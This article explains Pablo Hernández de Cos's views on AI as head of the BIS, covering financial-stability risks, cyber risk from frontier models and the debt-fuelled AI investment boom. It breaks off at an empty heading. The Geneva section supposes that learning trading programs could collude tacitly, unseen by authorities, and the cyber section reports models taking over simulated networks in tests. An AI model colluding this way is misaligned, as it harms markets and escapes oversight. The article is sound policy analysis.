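# Pablo Hernández de Cos on artificial intelligence as head of the Bank for International Settlements

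## The post, and what he had said about AI before July 2025

Pablo Hernández de Cos is a Spanish economist who became General Manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on 1 July 2025. The BIS, based in Basel, Switzerland, is owned by central banks and helps them cooperate. In that post he has spoken about how artificial intelligence (AI) can help both central banks and cyber attackers, about the AI investment boom and its growing reliance on debt, and about AI's effects on growth, jobs, inflation and interest rates. In late November 2026 Economía Digital reported, in *Pablo Hernández de Cos, nuevo presidente del Banco Central Europeo* (2026), that he would succeed Christine Lagarde as president of the European Central Bank (ECB) on 8 February 2027, about nineteen months after he took up the BIS post.

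### What the General Manager can and cannot do

The BIS says its purpose is to support central banks' pursuit of monetary and financial stability through international cooperation. It offers them banking services, compiles statistics, publishes research and hosts the committees in which central bankers and bank supervisors meet. Its Innovation Hub builds experimental technology with central banks. Journalists often call the BIS the central bankers' central bank, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that it does not act as a lender of last resort to institutions such as the US Federal Reserve, which can create its own money.

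A General Manager can therefore bring governors together, steer what the staff study and publish, back technical experiments and speak from a prominent position. He cannot set an interest rate or order a commercial bank to hold more capital, and he has no authority over the companies that develop AI. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that the BIS hosts, sets the international rules for banks. It wrote Basel III, the capital and liquidity standards that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09 (Fortune loosely credited the BIS itself). The Committee cannot legislate either. In *Trust, digitalisation and banking*, Hernández de Cos (2022) called its decisions soft law, which members implement through their own domestic rules. In a March 2026 speech that the BIS published, he described the Basel standards as a common minimum that countries can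 and should exceed where their banks' risks warrant it.

As General Manager he also sits on the body of governors and heads of supervision that oversees the Committee, and on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies. These seats give him influence over others' decisions. The ECB presidency will give him a direct part in setting interest rates for the euro area, which the BIS post does not.

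According to his official BIS biography, *Pablo Hernández de Cos*, he was Governor of the Bank of Spain from 2018 to 2024 and chaired the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision from 2019 to 2024. His two best-documented statements on AI from before July 2025 date from the last months of that chairmanship and mostly express the concerns of a bank supervisor.

### Financial regulation as a model for AI: January 2024

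The earlier statement covered more than banking. On 15 January 2024 the Financial Times published comments from an interview with him, and his central bank, the Banco de España, posted the full text as *Remarks by the Governor and Chair of the BCBS*. *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024) quoted from that text at length. He said that financial stability was only one dimension of AI and that other consequences might matter more. If badly managed, he said, they "could change the course of history not necessarily for the good".

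Hernández de Cos thought that problems such as AI and climate change were impossible to solve without a common international agreement because they cross borders, and that an uncoordinated response was less likely to be the right one. Financial regulators had kept coordinating while cooperation was failing in other fields, and he suggested that governments could perhaps draw on that experience to some extent for AI.

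The qualification "to some extent" matters because bank supervisors start from an unusually strong position. A bank needs a licence to operate and must open its books to inspectors, and a series of costly crises has persuaded governments that weak banks in one country can hurt another. In early 2024, few governments had comparable powers over AI developers or agreed on which harms to prevent. The Basel process is also slow. In October 2024, some sixteen years after the crisis that prompted Basel III, Hernández de Cos's successor as chair of the Basel Committee, Erik Thedéen, was still urging members to implement the outstanding parts in full and consistently in a speech (BIS, 2024). Financial regulation shows that rival states can agree on technical minimum rules and keep to most of them, but it is a less reassuring precedent for anyone who expects AI to change faster than banking did.

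### "Managing AI in banking": April 2024

Three months later, Hernández de Cos (2024) discussed AI in his own field in *Managing AI in banking*, a speech in Washington on 17 April to the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms. He opened with the historian Melvin Kranzberg's maxim that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. He noted that people usually weighed gains in efficiency and risk management against worries about data privacy, reputation and "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models present as fact. These all concern individual banks. He asked instead whether AI would on balance help or harm the stability of the whole financial system, and did not claim to have a definitive answer.

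Banks had for many years used machine learning, which finds patterns in data and uses them to predict, for instance when deciding whom to lend to. The new development in 2024 was generative AI, above all the large language models behind chatbots, and banks had moved from talking about it to investing in it. An older model did one task, and specialists had to code it and train it on data gathered for that task. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words and can do many tasks, such as summarising a contract or answering a customer. Banks can therefore use such models across many activities long before anyone has a record of how they behave in bad times. Hernández de Cos's main reservation was that nobody had yet seen how AI performed over a full financial cycle, the long swing in which credit and asset prices rise together and later fall together, and that this test might be some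 time off.

He argued that AI models left unchecked could amplify a future banking crisis. According to *Banks' AI models are flawed* in Central Banking, he said the models rely heavily on historical patterns and do not capture how people behave under stress, so they can strengthen the parts of the financial cycle that are already self-reinforcing. He called the risk of misspecification, where a model's assumptions do not fit the world, "incredibly high".

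Suppose, for example, that many banks use models trained on data from a decade of rising house prices. Defaults are rare in the data, so the models rate new mortgages as safe. The banks lend more and house prices rise further, which seems to confirm the ratings. When prices fall, borrowers and investors begin to act in ways that are rare in the data. The models now rate the same loans as dangerous, all the banks cut lending or sell assets within a short time, and their selling pushes prices down further.

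Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) explained in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* why more data of the ordinary kind would not solve the problem. Financial crises are rare and each is largely unique, so a technique that learns from many similar examples has little to learn from.

Much of this was also true of the statistical models banks used before AI, which relied on past data and failed in 2008. The warning is specific to AI only if AI makes that weakness worse. There are reasons to think it can, since AI models are harder to explain and act faster, and many banks may rent them from the same few suppliers. In April 2024 this argument rested on reasoning about how AI could cause harm, because no crisis had yet tested it. Optimists also lacked evidence, because the models had not been tested through a financial cycle, and his caution on that point was well founded.

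*Banks told to anticipate risks from using AI, machine learning* (Jones, 2024) reports Hernández de Cos as saying that banks must anticipate and oversee AI's dangers "both at the micro and the macro level" and build them into everyday risk management and governance. In practice, this makes a bank's board and senior managers responsible, and they cannot leave the work to the technology department or the supplier. At the micro level, the concern is the soundness of the individual bank, which can examine its own models. The macro level is harder because a bank cannot see how many competitors rely on the same model and has no reason of its own to pay for the damage that simultaneous selling does to others. Someone who can see the whole system has to monitor that risk, which is why he also called on central banks and supervisors to adapt to the new conditions.

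He applied the same reasoning across borders, which led to the question in the speech's full title, "are we ready to cooperate?" He said digital innovation would tie financial firms more closely to one another, across countries and sectors, and authorities would have to work together on a suitable regulatory baseline for AI. In his March 2026 speech he gave the general reason for cooperating, which is that without global standards, rules fragment, firms shift business to wherever the rules are lightest, and countries may compete by weakening them. In the April 2024 speech he thought the challenges could be overcome if authorities adjusted and cooperated, and he promised a fuller Basel Committee report on the digitalisation of finance.

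Other official bodies later reached similar diagnoses. In November 2024, the FSB (2024) found that AI could raise systemic risk through dependence on outside suppliers, correlated market behaviour, cyber attacks and faulty models. It judged that existing rules covered many of these weaknesses but that more work might be needed. In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), the European Union's watchdog for the financial system as a whole, listed AI's reliance on past data among its concerns because it could lead to excessive risk-taking ahead of rare events. This agreement makes the mechanism more credible, though the authorities were reasoning about the same possibilities and had no AI-driven banking crisis to study.

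### The BIS position he inherited

The BIS set out its own position in *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), two months after the Washington speech and a year before he arrived. It was the third chapter of that year's Annual Economic Report, the BIS's flagship assessment of the world economy. Hyun Song Shin, then head of research, presented the analysis at the annual general meeting on 30 June, in a speech of the same title (Shin, 2024). The BIS considered central banks both as stewards of an economy that AI would change and as users of AI.

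The BIS's reasoning on financial stability was close to his. It warned that if firms rely on the same few algorithms, they may herd, hoard cash, run from weak institutions and sell assets in haste, all faster than any human could. It attributed the small number of suppliers to "data gravity". Building a leading model requires a huge initial investment, but adding more data costs almost nothing, so companies that already hold the most data make better tools, attract more users and collect still more data. A failure at one supplier, or an attack on it, could then hit many banks at once. The BIS was more doubtful about the models' abilities, a judgement that later models have made out of date. It cited tests in which language models solved a well-known logic puzzle but stumbled when someone changed the names and dates.

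Most of what was new in the chapter was outside banking. The BIS expected AI to raise productivity, and so the amount an economy can supply. It cited early studies of customer-support staff, college-educated professionals given writing tasks, and programmers. It also expected AI to add to demand through firms' investment. The effect on household spending was harder to predict because it would depend on how much more productive AI made workers, how many new tasks it created and how many existing jobs it removed.

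Central banks care about supply and demand because the balance between them moves prices. Most large central banks practise some form of inflation targeting, which means they announce a numerical goal for the yearly rise in prices and adjust policy to bring inflation back to it. In the euro area the goal is 2%, which Hernández de Cos referred to in Banco de España's *Interview with the Governor published in the Cypriot newspaper Politis* (2024). The main tool is the policy interest rate, a short-term rate that the central bank controls and that affects the cost of loans and mortgages. Raising it slows price rises by discouraging borrowing and spending, and lowering it does the reverse.

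An interest rate is high or low relative to a benchmark called the natural rate of interest, or r-star, which is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The neutral policy rate is roughly r-star plus expected inflation. With r-star at 1% and expected inflation at 2%, a policy rate of 3% is neutral. If r-star then rises to 2% and nobody notices, the neutral rate becomes 4%, and a central bank that stays at 3% is stimulating the economy without knowing it. Central banks can make this mistake because economists can only estimate r-star, not observe it. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) lists r-star among the benchmarks that the AI boom may shift.

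The BIS's main recommendation in 2024 for central banks as users of AI was a "community of practice" in which they would share knowledge, data, methods and AI tools. The case for it was partly economic, since building models takes scarce staff and computing power, buying them means depending on outside companies, and sharing eases both problems.

The BIS also had experimental evidence from an Innovation Hub project named Aurora. The project team created artificial payment records with simulated money laundering hidden in them, trained several models on known cases and tested them on records the models had not seen. They compared data kept inside each bank with data pooled across a country and across borders. Machine learning beat the fixed rules that most countries use, and it worked especially well on pooled data. Pooling suits this task because criminals move funds between banks so that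 no single bank sees the pattern. But the data were synthetic, and the result is little guide to whether pooling would improve, say, an inflation forecast. The BIS's own warning about common algorithms also applies to shared tools, since supervisors who all depend on one model would miss the same problems.

### How much authority each source carries

Hernández de Cos's speeches and interviews are the best evidence of his own views, but the office he held at the time matters. In Washington in April 2024 he spoke as chair of the Basel Committee and said his views were not necessarily those of the BIS or its members, so that speech should not be read as BIS policy. Since July 2025 he has spoken as head of the BIS, which gives his words more weight in Basel, though they do not bind any central bank.

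The BIS publishes the Annual Economic Report in its own name, and the report is the most reliable guide to its position. The 2024 edition came out under Hernández de Cos's predecessor, Agustín Carstens, and the 2026 edition under Hernández de Cos, who presented it to the press with two colleagues.

Signed research by BIS staff carries less institutional authority. The paper on AI and r-star, for example, is number 130 in the BIS Bulletins, a series of short papers whose standard disclaimer attributes the views to the writers and not necessarily to the BIS or its member central banks. Aldasoro and colleagues thank Hernández de Cos, among others, for comments and suggestions, but this does not commit him to the paper's conclusions. Its figures are part of his case only where he uses them himself.

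## Central banks' own use of AI, their cooperation and cyber risk, from July 2025

On 10 September 2025, ten weeks after becoming General Manager, Hernández de Cos gave a keynote at the BIS Innovation Summit in Basel, the Innovation Hub's yearly meeting of central bankers, regulators, technology companies and academics. Much of the programme was about AI (BIS, 2025). A panel on the use of AI in monetary policy, compliance and supervision immediately followed his speech. The next day included a technical session on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of tasks with little human direction.

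### What central banks do with AI

Central banks were using AI well before Hernández de Cos became head of the BIS. In its notes for one session, the BIS described them as early adopters of machine learning for statistics, economic analysis, supervision and the oversight of payment systems. A month later, Tao Zhang, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, gave a fuller account in a speech in Mumbai, speaking in a personal capacity.

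Much of the work described in *Artificial intelligence and central banks* (Zhang, 2025) is about assessing the economy sooner. Statistical offices publish output figures weeks after a quarter ends, but a central bank has to set interest rates without waiting for them. "Nowcasting" estimates the current state of the economy from data that already exist, and AI can draw on consumption patterns and signs of supply-chain bottlenecks as they appear. The Bank of Canada uses AI with detailed data to track economic activity, demand for banknotes and sentiment in key sectors.

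For payments, Zhang pointed to graph neural networks, which treat accounts as points and transfers as lines between them, and learn to recognise suspicious clusters. A €900 transfer may look harmless on its own, but less so if it is one of forty sent from different accounts to the same destination within an hour.

Zhang gave no figures for how far AI had improved a forecast or how much fraud it had caught, so his examples are better evidence of adoption than of benefit. He also warned that many models are opaque. A central bank has to justify its decisions to parliament and the public, which is hard if those decisions rest on a model its own staff do not understand.

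That concern complicates the choice between buying a model and building one. The BIS had discussed this choice in 2024 in terms of scarce resources and dependence on suppliers. An outside model is quicker to deploy but less transparent, while an in-house model gives more control. Zhang did not say which is better in general.

### AI and bank supervision: the Geneva speech

In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, a speech given in Geneva on 4 March 2026, Hernández de Cos (2026) discussed how regulators could simplify bank rules without weakening them, using technology as one example. He cited estimates that supervisory reporting accounts for about 1.5% of European banks' total operating costs, and said automated compliance and real-time data checks could reduce such costs.

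He gave the example of Project Mandala, in which the Innovation Hub aims to write compliance procedures into a common protocol. If software can read two countries' rules for a payment, a bank's system can check the payment against both before sending it. This mostly automates written rules and does not depend on a model that learns from data. He offered Mandala to prompt discussion and said his examples were not policy recommendations.

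He also asked whether some of the complexity in the rules could move into supervision, where officials judge each bank individually. Supervisors would then need better tools and the ability to spot weaknesses early. He said elsewhere in the speech that AI can support supervisors, though he did not propose it for this purpose. AI could help here, but if a model's warning is part of the reason a supervisor orders a bank to hold more capital, the bank will want that warning explained.

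He kept the core of his April 2024 warning about AI and financial crises and extended it. Models may behave alike because they are trained on similar data, and also because they have similar objectives. Two banks could train their models on different records and still sell the same bonds on the same morning if both have set their models to limit losses over the next day. Giving banks more varied data would not remove that risk.

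He added that AI-powered trading may lead to collusion among traders. Trading programs that learn by trial and error could each come to compete less aggressively, because aggressive competition provokes rivals and lowers everyone's profit. This could happen without any person agreeing to it, so authorities looking for evidence of an agreement would find none. Zhang raised a similar possibility in Mumbai.

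The BIS had warned in 2024 about reliance on a few AI suppliers. In Geneva, Hernández de Cos extended this concern to banks' outside technology providers in general. He said that bank supervision follows global standards but oversight of important parts of the digital system remains patchy, and he wanted authorities to close that gap. He returned to AI in October 2026 in *BIS's Hernández de Cos on AI, non-bank risk and tokenisation*, an interview with Hinge (2026) for the trade publication Central Banking.

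### The Innovation Hub and a narrower strategy

The BIS tries to turn these ideas into working tools through its Innovation Hub. At the 2025 summit it presented three projects, Spectrum, Neo and Insight, as examples of AI and big data in central banking, with uses in monetary policy, supervision and regulatory technology. In a session on financial crime, it presented Aurora, the money-laundering experiment, along with Mandala and Hertha, and said that two other projects, Polaris and Raven, could later help build a broader framework against such crime.

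These projects were at different stages. Aurora had produced the experimental results that the BIS cited in 2024, before Hernández de Cos arrived. In Project Agorá, the Hub and seven central banks are testing a shared ledger for large cross-border payments, and Zhang said only that AI models may be used there in future to make compliance more efficient. The summit also had a session on how central banks were moving from asking whether a new technology can work to asking whether and how they should use it.

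Hernández de Cos took up that question of selection in June 2026, in the *General Manager's foreword* to the BIS's annual report for 2025/26, which covers the institution's own activities and is separate from the Annual Economic Report. He wrote that the BIS had begun a new strategic plan, in consultation with its stakeholders, to run until its centenary in 2030. After a "significant expansion" of activities, the BIS would focus on consolidation. Its priorities include analysis focused on central banks' core mandates, technological experiments that exploit opportunities and manage risks, and better banking services.

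He said the BIS had already been reviewing its portfolio of technology projects and consolidating its areas of work during the year, while developing its "foresight" capabilities, which means looking ahead for new digital risks and subjects worth an experiment. BIS researchers had also explored uses of AI, including AI agents for cash management in payment systems, the subject of a November 2025 staff working paper. The strategy was still mainly a set of intentions, and he did not name any AI project that the BIS would expand or close.

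Lack of money does not seem to explain the narrowing, since the BIS reported a net profit of 1,018 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, in what he called an exceptionally strong year. The narrowing probably means that AI projects will need a clear connection to price stability or financial stability to continue, which favours tools for forecasting, supervision and payment security.

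Whether this also favours cooperation depends on what the BIS does with the tools it keeps. In 2024 the BIS urged central banks to share AI tools and knowledge. A few well-maintained tools would be more useful to a small central bank than a long list of finished prototypes, but only if the Hub or its members pay to keep them running. Hernández de Cos moves to the ECB in February 2027, so his successor will have to make most of those choices.

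### The argument that AI favours cyber attackers

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually able to find and exploit software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. The model was an obvious subject for the foresight that Hernández de Cos wanted. In July, in BIS Bulletin 129, *A Mythos moment?*, four BIS economists examined what such models meant for the financial system (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). They thank Hernández de Cos for comments, though the views are theirs.

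The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, passed 71.4%. In the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, each of the two models took over the whole network in some of its attempts. The short interval between the models matters as much for policy as the scores, because it means that one company's decision to restrict its model could delay the spread of these abilities only briefly.

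Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues argued that defenders still have the harder task, because they must protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. Cheaper tools can therefore help attackers more, even if both sides adopt them at the same speed.

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system has such a flaw is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If the bank uses AI to cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 for every system, the probability falls to about 10%. If it does so for only 900 systems and leaves the 100 oldest, which are the hardest to fix, the probability is about 17%, and those 100 systems account for more than half of the remaining risk.

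Attacks are also becoming cheap. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that the computing for a full attack would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest. These estimates cover running an attack, whether or not it succeeds, so they understate the cost of a successful attack with a weaker model. They still suggest that cost will deter fewer people from trying.

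### Can defenders get there first?

The main reply to the Bulletin's argument is that defenders can have the best models first. Anthropic tried this with its restricted release, and there are signs that early access helps. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox web browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Newly catalogued critical flaws in all kinds of software also rose, from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, defenders with early access can find and fix many of them before attackers have equal tools.

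Aldasoro and colleagues cautioned that the count of known flaws also grows with the software industry and with the number of people looking for them, and that nobody yet knew whether the faster pace of Firefox fixes would last. Known flaws also still have to be repaired, and banks and payment systems are slow to install fixes everywhere because they run on layers of old and new software from many suppliers. A head start of a few weeks may be much too short for a bank that has to wait for its suppliers, even if it is enough for a browser maker that controls its own code.

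Although an attacker needs only one way in, entering a network is just the start of an attack. The attacker must then go unnoticed at every step, because the defender needs to detect only one. In the 32-step simulation, an attacker with a 10% chance of being detected at each step would have only about a 3% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.9^32). The defender's advantage shrinks if AI lets attackers move faster than a bank's staff can react, which is why Aldasoro and colleagues wanted the industry's exercises to assume shorter attack times.

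The argument that attackers have an advantage is therefore strong for gaining entry but weaker for an attack as a whole. The Bulletin itself concluded that the effect on the financial system over the medium term would depend on who has access to the best tools, who can afford the computing power to run them, and what each side stands to gain.

Hernández de Cos (2026) gave the argument only a few sentences in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech mostly about the economy that he delivered in Mumbai on 10 September 2026. Citing the Bulletin, he said that new models can aid both attackers and defenders but that AI "may" tilt the balance towards attackers. He kept the Bulletin's caution but left out its conditions, from which policymakers can see what they could change.

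Aldasoro and colleagues based their case for public action on an externality, a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. A bank that looks for flaws in widely used software pays for the search, but every other user shares the benefit of what it finds, so each bank searches too little. The remedies they proposed include coordinated scanning for flaws, faster exchange of information across borders, and arrangements for defenders to get frontier models before attackers do. They also suggested that operators of critical payment and trading systems help test new models before release.

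The BIS can help central banks share what they learn, although Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledged that geopolitics limits the exchange of threat intelligence. AI companies and national governments decide who gets a model early. Research cited by Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms withstand cyber risk best when they combine AI tools with their own AI development. Access alone may therefore not be enough, and a small central bank would need trained people as well as a licence.

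### The Financial Stability Board's work in 2026

The FSB, on which Hernández de Cos represents the BIS, took a similar view at about the same time. At the end of August 2026 its chair, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to finance ministers and central bank governors from the G20 group of large economies. According to the FSB (2026), he described the effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI models. The BIS hosts the FSB's secretariat and the two bodies share members, so the FSB's view does not independently confirm the BIS's.

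Bailey went further than Hernández de Cos did in Mumbai. He called on governments to support the safe and responsible release of models as a priority, which would involve AI developers, whom financial supervisors do not control. He also stressed that financial firms must be able to respond to and recover from attacks, and that their main technology suppliers must be resilient. Recovery is a sensible answer to the attackers' advantage, because a bank that cannot be sure of keeping everyone out can still limit the damage by restoring its services quickly.

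The FSB's most detailed work on AI that year dealt mainly with how financial firms should adopt the technology themselves. On 10 June the FSB put 12 practices out for consultation in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Four concern how the whole organisation is run, including the duties of the board, and six concern individual uses of AI, from the choice of model and data to human oversight. The remaining two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. On cyber risk, firms should include AI-related attacks in their exercises, share information and, where appropriate, use AI to defend themselves.

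These two practices come closest to the concerns in the Bulletin, but attackers can still use AI against a bank that uses none. The FSB also described the practices as a menu and said it did not intend them as an international standard. They are therefore less binding than the Basel rules, which members undertake to implement. In mid-October, DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported on the resulting framework. Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) covered the chair's plans for further work the same week.

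In January 2024 Hernández de Cos had suggested that governments might learn from how financial regulators cooperate. On AI, the regulators in the FSB have so far produced voluntary practices for the firms they oversee, and have had to ask governments to deal with the companies that build the models.

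## The AI investment boom and the risk of a bust, in the June 2026 report

On 28 June 2026 the BIS published its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, and Hernández de Cos presented it to the BIS's annual general meeting in a speech, *Strengthening foundations for the future*. He named four pressure points for the world economy: the return of inflation, exuberance about AI, weaknesses in the financial system that could amplify a shock, and strained public finances. He called AI the most consequential technological advance of this generation and thought its productivity gains would probably arrive eventually. But he worried that companies competing to dominate the market could invest too much in the meantime, increasingly with borrowed money.

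He had raised parts of this in April, in an interview with the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the BIS posted in May as *Global economic outlook, financial stability risks, stablecoins and central bank independence* (2026). Investors were buoyant, he said, because they were optimistic about AI and expected a quick end to the war in the Middle East. If they were wrong, he said, "I can easily see the potential for abrupt market corrections". He did not say that AI shares were overpriced. He also said that AI firms had at first paid for their investment with internal funds and equity but now depended on outside finance, and that trouble at one important company could spread through the sector.

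The June warning was also stronger than BIS staff's assessment in January. In *Financing the AI boom* (BIS, 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged that the risks to the economy and financial stability appeared moderate, although the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. They published the research under their own names, so the difference does not prove that the BIS's position had changed.

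### How AI spending held up growth

In early 2025 many forecasters expected new US tariffs to slow the world economy sharply. Growth held up better than they feared, partly because importers paid tariffs averaging about 10%, well below the announced peak of more than 25%, and partly because firms rerouted their trade. AI-related investment also helped, contributing roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025 by some estimates that the BIS cited.

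A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, and Asian economies gain by exporting the chips and equipment inside. Optimism about AI also pushed up share prices, which made households richer and more willing to spend. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate a country's output, and US imports of AI equipment rose sharply, so the one-point figure overstates the net contribution if the estimates leave out that subtraction.

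Growth also depends on how much investment rises from year to year. If companies spend $400 billion one year and $800 billion the next, they add $400 billion to demand. If they spend $800 billion again in the third year, they add nothing more. The boom could therefore stop supporting growth if investment levelled off, even without a crash.

### From boom to bust

Most of the spending comes from a few hyperscalers, the very large technology firms that own most cloud computing capacity. The BIS expected the five largest (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to spend over $1 trillion in 2025 and 2026 on AI-related capital expenditure (capex), mainly data centres, chips and power supply. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reported that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capex in 2025 and that forecasters expected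 roughly double that in 2026. It said these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion.

The BIS found that the commitments were growing faster than the firms' earnings and free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investment. Some hyperscalers have therefore borrowed. According to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026), they issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities of over five years. Even if all of that went into capex, it would have covered only about a quarter of the $380 billion, so the firms still paid for most of their investment themselves. The long maturities protect them from having to refinance at a bad moment, but some of the chips may be obsolete before the debt falls due.

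Other borrowers in the AI supply chain are weaker and harder to observe. Many use private credit, loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly to companies with little public disclosure. Press coverage of the June report, such as Wu's *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (2026), emphasised the BIS's concern about loosely regulated private lenders. The March study found, however, that the hyperscalers' main source of finance had been the ordinary bond market.

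According to the BIS, direct lending funds, the dominant lenders in private credit, had quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. If a fifth of those loans became worthless, the funds would lose about 3% of their assets, which most could survive. The larger danger is that investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans will try to withdraw from all of them. Some funds open to retail investors had already sold assets to meet withdrawal requests. Several funds also often lend to the same software company, so one default can cause losses at many funds. Some of those software companies could struggle even if AI succeeds, because it may replace their products.

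A hyperscaler can also expand by leasing a data centre that another company has borrowed to build. The builder carries the debt, and because the long lease includes an exit clause, it may lose its tenant if demand for AI is weak. The BIS said companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly and warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

The BIS was also concerned about circular financing, in which a chip maker or cloud firm buys a stake in an AI firm that commits to buy its chips or computing power. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI developer, which spends the money on the maker's chips. The chip maker delivers the chips and reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has yet paid for an AI service. The developer may earn the money back, but if it fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a major customer.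 The BIS estimated that circular deals and outsourced data centres together made up a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue.

A bust could start if AI earned less than investors expected. They would become less willing to fund it, and the hyperscalers would cut capital spending. Builders and equipment suppliers would lose revenue but still owe their debts. The BIS was particularly concerned about engineering and construction contractors, whose finances are comparatively weak. Higher interest rates could start the same sequence, as could shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. These shortages also encourage firms to reserve future capacity through long contracts, which would leave them more exposed if demand fell short.

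Share prices would fall too, and the BIS thought this could reduce consumption more than past corrections did because households hold more of their wealth in shares. For illustration, if households cut their spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, a $10 trillion loss on their shares would reduce consumption by $300 billion. Households outside the United States would also lose money. US companies, many of which have little to do with AI, make up about 64% of the MSCI global index, so a fund that tracks the index would lose about 19% if US shares fell by 30% and all others held steady.

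Credit would then tighten well beyond the technology sector. When a company's shares fall, the market's estimate of how far its assets exceed its debts falls too. Lenders see a higher risk of default, so they charge more or refuse to lend. Smaller companies, which account for a large share of job creation, could lose access to private credit, and banks could lose money on their loans to private credit funds. The BIS acknowledged that large simultaneous falls in shares and corporate bonds are rare, and cited the 2008 financial crisis and March 2020 as examples.

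By June, the cost of insuring some AI firms' debt against default had begun to rise, while investors in their shares still expected large gains. Lenders and shareholders could have the same expectations for AI and still react differently, because a lender gets back at most the loan and its interest, while a shareholder keeps the profit if AI does very well. A wider range of possible outcomes can therefore make shares more attractive and bonds less so.

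### Why rivals overspend

The BIS's concern, as Fortune (2026) summed it up, is that every major hyperscaler is making the same huge bet at the same time. The BIS modelled this as a contest, and Rungcharoenkitkul published the details about two weeks after the report in a working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026).

A simple textbook contest, which is not the BIS model, shows the basic problem. Five equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. In equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its spending alone, each spends 0.16V and together they spend 0.8V. If V is $1,000 billion, each firm spends $160 billion, receives $200 billion and makes a profit of $40 billion.

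All five firms would do better if they all halved their spending, since each would still receive $200 billion while spending only $80 billion. But if only one firm halves its spending, it receives about $111 billion and its profit falls to about $31 billion. Each firm keeps spending because part of what it wins comes from its rivals, and it ignores their loss.

If the prize turns out to be worth half what the firms expected, they receive 0.5V between them after spending 0.8V, so together they lose 0.3V. They lose money whenever the prize is more than 20% smaller than they expected. With ten firms, they lose money if it is more than 10% smaller.

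In this textbook case the size of the prize is fixed, so extra spending by the group achieves nothing. AI investment does create value, and the BIS model accounts for that, as well as for debt and circular financing. The BIS compared the sector's net surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) in two scenarios. In the first, AI delivers all the expected revenue. In the second, AI's productivity is half what firms expected, some partnerships between hyperscalers and AI developers break up, and indebted firms have to sell assets cheaply. The surplus shrinks as firms commit more capex, and in the second scenario it can turn negative because the financial damage adds to the loss from lower productivity.

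In the working paper's cautious baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, rising to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales. AI hardware has few other uses, so firms that must sell it in a bust get little for it, and their losses grow with their debt. According to the paper, one firm's failure also spreads more easily when financial ties run through fewer firms. Having fewer competitors might therefore reduce wasteful spending but make each failure more dangerous.

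These results depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. If several AI companies can prosper at once, each has less reason to race. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos on cyber tests within weeks, which is some evidence that a lead is hard to keep. Firms that spend heavily to dominate the market, and their investors, may still lose money if none of them does, even if AI works as well as they hoped.

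### Canals, railways and the dotcom boom

The BIS compared the AI boom with four earlier ones: US canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. It said that in each case a real technological breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and the economy went into recession when investment reversed. These cases show that a technology can be enormously useful while many of its investors lose money, so AI's usefulness does not guarantee that the AI boom is safe.

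They are much weaker evidence of how likely a bust is, since a list of booms that ended badly cannot show how many ended well. To estimate the odds, a researcher would have to define a technology boom in advance, find every case that fits, and count how many led to a recession. Those cases might include the cloud data centres that the hyperscalers built in the 2010s, which did not cause a general bust, although that build-out was much smaller. Overinvestment was also not the only cause of the recessions that followed the four booms. For example, bank failures and monetary policy did much to deepen the depression that began in 1929.

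The BIS's chart of the five booms also measures them differently. For AI it uses the capital spending of a few hyperscalers since 2023, but for the railway mania it uses all real investment in Britain, and for the 1920s all private fixed investment in the United States. A narrower measure makes a boom look steeper. If an industry accounts for a tenth of national investment and quadruples its spending while other investment stays the same, national investment rises by only 30%. The chart is therefore weak evidence that AI investment is growing unusually fast by historical standards.

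The contest model does not provide fully independent support for the warning, because the BIS based the model's numbers partly on evidence from past technology booms. The best evidence is the growing debt, the circular deals and the gap between spending and cash flow, all of which can be observed today.

### Revenues and share prices since June

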